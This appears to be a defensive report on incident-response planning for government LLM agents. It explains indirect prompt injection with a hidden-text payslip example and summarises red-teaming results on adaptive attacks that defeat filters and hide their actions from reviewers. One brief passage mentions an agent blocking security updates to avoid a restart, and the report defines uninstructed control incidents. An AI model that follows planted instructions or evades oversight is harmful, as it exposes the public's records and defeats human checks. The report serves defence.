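# Incident-response planning for government AI systems under attack

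## How LLM systems work and what incident response is

Incident response is the work of detecting an attack on an organisation's computer systems, limiting the harm, finding out what happened, restoring service and informing the people who need to know. Government agencies have long planned for break-ins, stolen passwords and ransomware. Many public bodies now also use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. They answer the public's questions, summarise files and draft letters, and some look up or change records with little human supervision. An attacker can mislead these systems with well-placed text alone, so a response plan has to begin with how that text reaches them.

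An LLM system is an application made up of a model and its instructions, data sources, tools and stored memory. It is an agent if it chooses and carries out actions through its tools with limited human supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that equips the model with tools. Larger agents contain several sub-agents and a program that coordinates them.

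### The path of a request

At a hypothetical benefits agency, applicants upload payslips, leases and medical letters through a website. A caseworker asks an LLM agent to check an application, and the agent reads the uploads, searches the agency's case files and drafts a letter to the applicant. The caseworker reads the draft before it goes out.

The software starts each session with the system instructions, which the agency's developers wrote in advance. For the benefits agent, these might run to several pages and cover the benefits it handles, the tone of its letters and the records it must not disclose. The user message follows, which in this case is the caseworker's request to check a particular application.

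The model has no information about this applicant because its training ended before the application arrived. The software around it therefore extracts the text of the uploads and searches a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents, for passages from the agency's rules that are relevant to the case. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software adds the retrieved passages to the instructions and the request, then sends all of it to the model.

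The model can only produce more text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the case files for this claim number". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search under an account the agency has set up for the agent, and appends the results to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. An agent may repeat this loop many times before it produces its final output, in this case a draft letter and a note on the caseworker's screen.

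The model retains nothing between sessions. If the agent seems to remember an applicant from last week, that is because the software saved notes, which serve as the agent's memory, and put them back into the model's input text when the new session began.

A responder needs this map before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises organisations to catalogue the accounts and keys their AI systems use. He also advises tracing data from end to end, including retrieval sources and everything that enters or leaves the model. The accounts deserve particular attention. If the benefits agent's search tool runs under an account that can open every case file in the agency, anyone who steers the agent can reach those files too.

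### One stream of text

The model receives the system instructions, the caseworker's request, the payslip and the search results as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system instructions more weight than the rest. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training makes the extra weight likely without guaranteeing it. Nothing inside the model checks whether a sentence came from someone authorized to give instructions before that sentence affects the result. A database, by contrast, can accept a command and the data it applies to through separate channels.

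Prompt injection exploits this mixing. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it takes two forms:

- Direct prompt injection is text that the user types. At the benefits agency it could come from a dishonest caseworker or from an outsider with a stolen login. If the agency ever opened the agent to the public as a chat service, it could come from anyone.
- Indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. The user may be entirely innocent and never see it.

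Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip that contains an instruction in white type on a white background, directing the agent to find another claimant's file and put the details in the letter. The caseworker sees an ordinary payslip, but the extraction software picks up the hidden words along with the visible ones, and both reach the model in the same form. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the resulting search looks like any other search by the agent's account, and the agency sends the stolen details out in its letter unless the caseworker catches them.

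The attacker in this example needed no login to the agent, only the upload form that every applicant uses. A planted sentence can stay in the retrieval index for months before a search retrieves it. If the agent has copied the sentence into its memory, the sentence can reappear in later sessions even after someone deletes the original document. Many such attempts fail, and the success rate depends on the model, the safeguards around it and the attacker's patience.

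### What responders do, and the documents they work from

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61, NIST's main guide to the subject. It defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. Its definition of an incident is much narrower and comes from US law: an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or security policy. In plainer words, somebody reads or alters something they should not, or stops a service from working. At the benefits agency, a letter that discloses a stranger's income is an incident.

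Incident handlers confirm that an incident has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage, look for the cause and restore operations. Nelson and colleagues note that handlers once worked almost alone, but a response now also involves senior managers, lawyers, press officers, system owners and outside suppliers. So the agency has to decide in writing beforehand who does what.

The incident-response plan covers the whole organisation and sets out who holds which authority, how the agency ranks incidents by severity and whom it must inform. A playbook deals with one scenario, such as ransomware or a hijacked account, and lists the tasks to carry out. Nelson and colleagues recommend CISA's published playbooks as examples. A runbook is more concrete and gives the steps that named people follow for a given kind of incident.

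The plan might authorise the head of operations to take the benefits agent offline. A playbook for prompt injection would call for cutting the agent's access to case files before anyone investigates the cause. The runbook would name the engineer on duty and a deputy, specify which account to disable and in which console, and describe a test to confirm that the account no longer works. Many organisations use "playbook" and "runbook" interchangeably, so a document's level of detail is a better guide to its type than its title.

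Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that no agency can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest starting with procedures for the most common kinds of incident and for any process that people may need in an emergency, such as redeploying the system that handles everyone's logins.

### From a cycle to six functions

In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces NIST's guidance on incident response back to 1991 and SP 800-61 to 2004. The 2012 edition, Revision 2, set out the life cycle that many responders still have in mind. The cycle has four phases, but people often count six steps because one phase combines three jobs.

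Preparation comes first, when the agency trains staff, sets up logs and writes its runbooks. In detection and analysis, a caseworker might find an unfamiliar address in a draft letter, and the handlers then establish how it got there. Containment stops the incident from spreading or doing more harm before anyone knows its cause. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, in this case the doctored payslip and any notes the agent made from it. Recovery returns the agent to service. Afterwards, the team reviews what happened and uses the lessons to prepare for the next incident.

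According to Nelson and colleagues, that picture suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents now happen often, they do far more damage, and recovery can take weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore treats incident response as part of the everyday management of security risk. It distributes the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for organising security that many organisations already use:

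- Govern: set the strategy and policy for security risk, and monitor them.
- Identify: understand the current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore whatever the incident damaged.

Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Govern, Identify and Protect support it but also serve much wider purposes. Improvement, a category within Identify, covers collecting lessons from all six functions and feeding them back into those functions. The old phases correspond to the new functions as follows.

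| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 guide | At the benefits agency, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Deciding who may switch the agent off; listing its tools and accounts |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) | Spotting a search for a case that no caseworker asked about |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) | Disabling the search account; removing the payslip; restarting the agent |
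| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | Changing how the software screens uploads |

Improvement appears beside every phase except preparation, and this is the change that matters most in practice. Under the old cycle, responders saved lessons for the review at the end. Nelson and colleagues want responders to share them as soon as they find them. This makes sense for an agency under constant probing. If handlers discover a hidden line in a payslip on Monday morning, the people who screen uploads need to know that day, since other applicants may be trying the same trick.

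Revision 3 also dropped detailed guidance on handling incidents, on the grounds that the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for a single fixed publication to keep up. It instead provides a long table of desirable outcomes, each with a high, medium or low priority for incident response, and recommendations beside some of them. An agency can use the table to check its plan for gaps. The table doesn't include steps for shutting down an AI agent, so the agency has to write those itself.

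Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best, not necessarily the new one. In an abstract that NIST (2026) issued for a May 2026 workshop, more than a year after Revision 3 appeared, Saul still presented SP 800-61 as the older four-phase life cycle. He called it proven, but added that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. NIST, NSA and CISA use a different division in their joint guide: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that some of its practices may apply to those that deploy them.

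### AI in US guidance, and a change of name

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directed NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and incident-response teams' technical kits account for AI. It also called for revising CISA's playbooks to cover AI systems and to require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer and senior privacy official, among others. Agencies were to update their own playbooks to match.

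At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, announced that NIST would update its incident-response practices for attacks on AI and, separately, write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Nelson asked participants which real incidents would justify new guidance in SP 800-61, pointing out that AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deception, or a way for either side to work faster. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of that meeting, which had more than 400 participants, and still listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has meanwhile published an AI incident-response framework with a section on alignment with Revision 3. An agency writing its plan now must adapt the general guide to its AI agents without waiting for NIST.

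The "SI" in the bulletin's title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the term covers exactly what the existing legal definition of AI covers, and that earlier regulations, contracts and guidance keep their wording unless somebody amends them. The order does not use the term in the technology industry's usual sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

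Government agencies are inconsistent in what they call AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on the websites of major departments in December, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It helps to search under both names when looking for US guidance on incidents in AI systems.

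## Why the plan assumes that some attacks succeed

An agency that adapts NIST's general guidance to its own agents has to decide early how much to rely on keeping attackers out, and it can't rely on that entirely. Trying to mislead an LLM system takes almost no effort or money, so attackers can make a great many attempts, and no known safeguard stops them all. Sooner or later, one is likely to succeed. If the plan contains only preventive measures, the staff on duty will have no steps to follow when that happens.

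### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts went. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one in 200 of the doctored payslips uploaded to the benefits agency gets past the safeguards and steers the agent, an attacker who uploads ten has about a 5% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who uploads 200 has a 63% chance. On these assumptions, the agency faces the same risk from 200 strangers who each try once as from one attacker who tries 200 times.

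| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker reaches even odds of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts. A safeguard that cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.05%, raises that number to nearly 1,390. This helps because the extra attempts take time and give the agency more failures to notice, but an attacker who keeps trying will probably still succeed eventually.

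Real attempts are rarely independent. A more general formula lets the success rate change along the way. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An attacker who sends the same text repeatedly usually faces falling odds, since each failure suggests that the text doesn't work on this agent. An attacker who studies each reply and revises the text can expect rising odds. If the success rate starts at 0.5% and grows by half a percentage point with each attempt, ten attempts give a 24% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% if the rate stays at 0.5%.

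In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US centre first published in January 2025, government testers measured how much repeating an attack raises its chance of success. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing routine office work with simulated tools. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% of the time with 25 attempts.

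If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the success rate would have risen to almost 100%. It didn't, probably because the average covers very different tasks. Some attacks worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repetition adds little in either case. For example, an attack that always works on one agent in five and never on the other four has an average success rate of 20%, and after a thousand repetitions it will still have succeeded against only one agent in five. Whenever the rate varies between targets, putting the average into the simple formula overstates the risk. An agency can use the formula to see how fast small risks add up, but it shouldn't treat the result as a forecast.

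### Safeguards against attackers who adapt

In the same tests, tailoring attacks to the model raised the success rate more than repeating them did. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which they weren't designed for. Because attacks can transfer in this way, an agency gains less than it might hope from keeping its tools and data sources secret.

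Developers have proposed many safeguards, and their own tests often show almost no successful attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve of these defences and tuned their attacks to each one. In their automated attacks, a program generates candidate texts, observes how the defended system reacts, keeps the most promising candidates and varies them, over and over. They covered four types of defence:

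- **Added instructions.** Two of these defences mark off the trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted data. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- **Further training on examples of attacks.** For a model called MetaSecAlign, the success rate went from 2% on a standard test to 96%.
- **Filters.** A separate program screens the text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks got past three filters more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time.
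- **Hidden checks.** A system called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing of this design and 95% when the attacker knew it in full.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded.

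Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under harsh conditions. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score, which an applicant at the benefits agency would never see. They still think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences worked by restricting the agent's access. A payslip, however persuasive, can't make the agent open a case file that the agent's account has no permission to open. Access limits hold even when the model misbehaves, so a response plan can rely on them more than on defences meant to keep the model from being fooled.

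Most combinations of attack and safeguard have no published direct test. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources that had appeared by July 2026 and found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these cases (42%), and few of those showed strong protection.

### What the public competitions found

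Laboratory tests involve a few experts. The closest published approximation to a public website under constant probing is an open competition with prize money.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran an attack contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios gave the agents simulated tools and rules to follow, and attackers tried to get them to do things such as leak another patient's records or make a forbidden purchase. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour tested. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions with direct injection, typed into the chat, and 27.1% with indirect injection, hidden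 in material the agent reads. The benefits agency's upload form may therefore need more protection than the caseworker's chat window.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. The attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the harmful behaviours in one try, depending on the model, and close to 100% in ten tries for most models. Because these attacks had already worked before, the figures describe an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks rather than an average attacker.

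*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition on the same platform, in which participants had a harder goal. They had to make an agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and omit it from its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefits agency relies on a caseworker to read each draft letter, but a successful attack of this kind would leave the letter looking normal.

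Successes in that competition rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The crowd as a whole neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient, so a constant success rate is a fair first approximation for a large and mixed group of attackers. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more help than most real attackers get. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn.

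Attacks also carried over from one model to another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse did not hold. An attacker can therefore practise on a commercial model and use only the most successful attacks on the agency's website, so the agency's logs may contain only a small part of the failed attempts.

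Layered defences still take attackers considerable effort to defeat. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025, with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, which had simple safeguards, but only about 34% solved the final one, which required them to defeat several defences in sequence. This is a strong argument for agencies to use layers, although about a third of the players got through all of them within ten days.

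### How far newer models change the picture

Developers have made their models much harder to mislead since those competitions, so an agency that runs a recent model may reasonably doubt that it needs to plan for successful attacks. The best evidence for this view comes from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model.

In February 2026, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still worked often in some settings. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported from the system card. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, however, all 200 attempts failed. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Opus 4.8, published in May, showed that attacks on a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards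 and 0.5% with them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5, released in July, succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the route that matters most for an agent that reads uploads.

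An agency should take this progress seriously when it chooses a model, but some risk remains. If 129 scenarios are a fair sample and attackers fail in all of them, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The 2.0% figure corresponds to a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt if attempts are independent, and at that rate an attacker has roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too high for an attacker who repeats the same text, and may make it too low for one who learns from earlier attempts.

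The published figures also depend on the set-up tested. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it worked through a graphical screen, and most of the protection around Opus 4.8 came from safeguards outside the model. An agency that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards, and its agent will certainly have different tools. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, only weeks after Opus 5. The agency therefore needs results for the exact version it runs, as well as red-teaming (authorised attacks on its own system) to find out how that version behaves with the agency's tools.

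OpenAI, for its part, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted.

### Attacks on systems in use, and attacks made with AI

A competition can show how often attempts succeed, but not how many attempts an agency should expect. Evidence from systems in everyday use helps only a little in estimating that number. Security researchers have carried out indirect prompt injection against products in service, and Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of such cases from 2024 and 2025. A well-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025. Such cases show that commercial products have had the weakness outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often criminals or foreign states use it against public bodies.

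The US agency CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers the use of AI to attack ordinary networks. An agentic offensive framework is a set of software tools in which LLM agents carry out stages of a break-in automatically. By the date of the alert, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert reports no attack on an agency's own LLM system, so it is not evidence about attacks on government AI systems.

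Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. Greig also lists recent breaches at several federal departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, but does not attribute each of them to AI tools, so it would be wrong to count them all as AI-assisted, let alone as attacks on AI.

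The alert still matters for a plan that covers LLM systems. According to CISA, the frameworks don't change attackers' basic techniques but let them work faster and against more targets. Similar automation could also generate thousands of doctored uploads, which would move the agency to the right-hand columns of the table above. An intruder on the ordinary network may not even need to fool the model. An intruder who steals a key to the benefits agent's search account can read case files directly, and one who gains access to the retrieval index can plant instructions there.

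Responders also need to act quickly. Greig reports that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. If the benefits agency needs a management meeting before anyone may disable an account, the meeting could easily come too late. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and staff have tested.

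### The assumption in official guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies have applied this reasoning in joint guidance for organisations that use agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies are the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and NSA from the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to plan for agents that act in ways nobody expected, at least while the methods for securing and testing them are still developing. It ranks the ability to withstand, contain and undo harm above any gain in efficiency.

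The plan's assumption also covers an agent that goes wrong without any attacker. For example, an agent ordered to keep a server running might block security updates to avoid a restart. The people on duty often can't tell a malfunction from an attack at first, so it makes sense for the plan to address the unexpected behaviour before determining its cause.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, prevention fails without anyone noticing. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate and no alarm goes off. Security specialists call this the confused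 deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend measures to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Agents should have only the permissions their task requires and be unable to alter logs. A human should approve any action with serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Organisations should be able to return a system to an earlier version that behaved well. As part of preparing for deployment, they should also develop and test procedures to detect a compromised agent, contain it and recover.

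The six agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive material. The benefits agent does not meet that condition, because it reads payslips and medical letters. A public body could give the agent a narrower job, such as checking whether an application contains all the required documents, with no access to other people's files. If the body keeps the wider job, it accepts a risk that the agencies advise against and needs a stronger response plan.

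## Which events count as incidents and how severe they are

A public body that accepts these risks has to decide in advance which events will trigger its response. Young (2025), as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told federal agencies in the memorandum *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* to expect constant scanning of any system accessible over the public internet. Some of these scans are legitimate, since one federal agency is allowed to run non-invasive scans of another's public systems without asking first.

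An upload form attracts similar attention. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 hostile uploads in a month, and five of them steer the agent. If staff open an incident file for every upload, they will have 995 files on failed attempts and may well miss the five that succeeded, but if they dismiss all hostile uploads as routine, they will miss all five. The plan needs a written rule for which uploads count as incidents, simple enough for a tired person on night duty to apply.

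### Probes, near misses and incidents

A probe is any attempt to find out whether a system will misbehave, even if the attempt fails. "Near miss" and "incident" describe the result of an attempt. Most probes result in neither and need only an entry in the log.

The doctored payslip could lead to any of these outcomes. If a filter rejects the file before the agent reads it, the event is only a probe. If the agent reads the hidden line and tries to open another claimant's file, but the database blocks the request, the event is a near miss, meaning that it caused no incident but foreseeably could have. If the file opens, the agency has an incident even if the caseworker catches the letter, because an outsider has made the agent retrieve records that did not belong in this case.

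US law makes it harder to separate incidents from other events. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) counts both an imminent danger and a violation of security or acceptable-use policy as incidents. Read literally, this definition could make any hostile upload an incident if it breaks the website's terms of use. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require agencies to report only incidents that potentially compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a federal system, though agencies may report other events voluntarily.

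A workable test for imminent danger is whether the danger is still present when staff find out. A refused search can remain a near miss because the danger has passed. If a letter containing a stranger's income is waiting in the outgoing mail queue, it is already an incident because someone has to stop it from going out.

### Attacks, misuse and malfunction

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency works with companies and other governments, adapted the legal definition to AI in a playbook. As Raunak and Cihon quoted it at NIST's May 2026 workshop, an AI cybersecurity incident actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system", or of information stored on any of them. Because the definition includes those other systems, if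 an attacker uses the benefits agent to corrupt the case database, the damage to the database is part of the same incident.

The JCDC definition leaves out FISMA's clause on policy violations. A caseworker who uses the agent to write private letters may violate policy without endangering any data, which would be an incident under FISMA but not under the JCDC playbook. A federal agency should use FISMA's broader definition to decide whether it has an incident, and the JCDC definition to decide whether the AI system was the target.

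Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of the AI itself, for instance by prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft or tampering with a supplier's component. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from using AI, or from its failure, when its security has not been compromised. Their examples include a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon, invented answers, and operational failures in critical infrastructure. NIST organised the workshop's main sessions and discussion groups around these categories, and its November summary of the workshop report still separates attacks on AI systems from harm by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

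An event counts as a security incident if it compromises the security of the AI system, whether or not anyone intended it. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, presented an older division into intentional incidents, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as user error. A fraudster who asks the benefits agency's chat service for help with a false claim acts intentionally but doesn't compromise the system, so the event is misuse under NIST's scheme. Nelson likewise excluded the use of AI to deceive people, for example by writing better phishing emails, from the JCDC definition.

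An agent can also do damage without being attacked. In their October 2026 guide, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set. Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers uninstructed. Other control incidents, such as an unauthorised payment, may involve no computer intrusion.

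The cybersecurity team should handle an attack on an AI agent, even when the agent appears to be out of control. But incident handlers rarely know the cause in the first hour, so the plan should let them rate the severity and act on it before they decide which category the incident belongs to.

### Three questions for rating severity

An agency can build its own severity scale from what the system could reach, what it did, and whether anyone can undo the effect. The agency learns these at different times. If it has kept its inventory of accounts and tools up to date, it knows before an incident what the system could reach. It learns what the system did from the logs, over hours or days. Whether the effect can be undone may depend on later details, such as who has already opened a letter.

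The final rating starts from what the system did:

| Severity | What the system did | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Affected a handful of people, or only the agency's own material | The agent copies a hidden instruction into its notes |
| 2, serious | Affected dozens of people or more, interrupted a service, or put one person in serious danger | The agent changes the bank details of 60 claimants |
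| 3, severe | Affected thousands of people, or stopped a service on which people depend | A whole region's payments stop |

Handlers then raise the rating by one level, to a maximum of 3, if the incident has an irreversible effect on someone outside the agency. The thresholds are only a starting point, and a small town would set them lower than a national pensions office would.

Once handlers have evidence that the agent followed hostile text, they set a provisional rating by assuming it did everything its accounts permitted, then lower the rating as they use the logs to rule out actions. If the search account can open the files of 400,000 claimants, every such case starts at severity 3. The case starts at 2 if the account can open only the application on the caseworker's screen and the agent can only draft a letter, because one person's data may still have been irreversibly disclosed. Giving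 an agent only the access its task requires, a practice called least privilege, therefore reduces both false emergencies and real damage.

### How the scale relates to the national score

US federal agencies also need to know how others will rate the event. CISA scores incidents with the Cyber Incident Scoring System, which has eight categories. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, which compares schemes among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes the calculation as a weighted average. If s₁ to s₈ are the scores in the eight categories and w₁ to w₈ their weights, the result is

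(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

on a scale from 0 to 100, which CISA converts into a coloured priority level.

Three of the eight categories correspond closely to the questions about what happened and whether it is reversible. Functional impact measures the effect on services, information impact describes the data lost or corrupted, and recoverability ranges from "regular", where the agency can predict the recovery time with its existing resources, to "not recoverable", such as when someone has published stolen data. Agencies supply these three and the network location of the activity. CISA itself determines the type of attacker, the dependence of other sectors and the potential national impact. The eighth category, observed activity, follows from the attack method if the agency knows it.

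CISA's location levels, which run from the outer edge of the office network to safety systems such as fire suppression, are a poor measure of what an attacker could reach through an AI agent. The benefits agent sits on an ordinary application server, so it ranks near the bottom of that range even if its account can open every case file. An agency that reports an incident should therefore state in words what the agent's accounts could open. CISA's list of attack methods dates from 2017 and has no entry for prompt injection. "Web" is the closest fit for an attack that arrived in a payslip through the upload form.

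An average can also hide a high score in a single category. With equal weights, an incident that scored 100 in one category and zero in the other seven would average 12.5. The actual weights differ, and NCCIC, the federal operations centre whose work CISA has taken over, uses notional values in its *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* and advises organisations to tailor them. An average suits a national centre that ranks reports from very different organisations, but someone deciding whether to switch off an agent immediately needs to know the worst effect. The agency's scale therefore starts from that effect and can only move up for irreversible harm.

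The two scales correspond only roughly, because CISA asks about harm to the country and the agency also has to think of individual claimants.

| National level | Effect on public safety, national security, the economy and similar interests | Nearest rating on the agency's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, negligible (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Probe or near miss |
| Baseline, minor (blue) | Highly unlikely | 1 |
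| Low (green) | Unlikely | 1 or 2 |
| Medium (yellow) | Possible | 2 or 3 |
| High (orange) | Likely and demonstrable | 3 |
| Severe (red) | Likely and significant | 3 |
| Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to lives, government stability or wide-scale critical infrastructure | 3 |

### The federal test for a major incident

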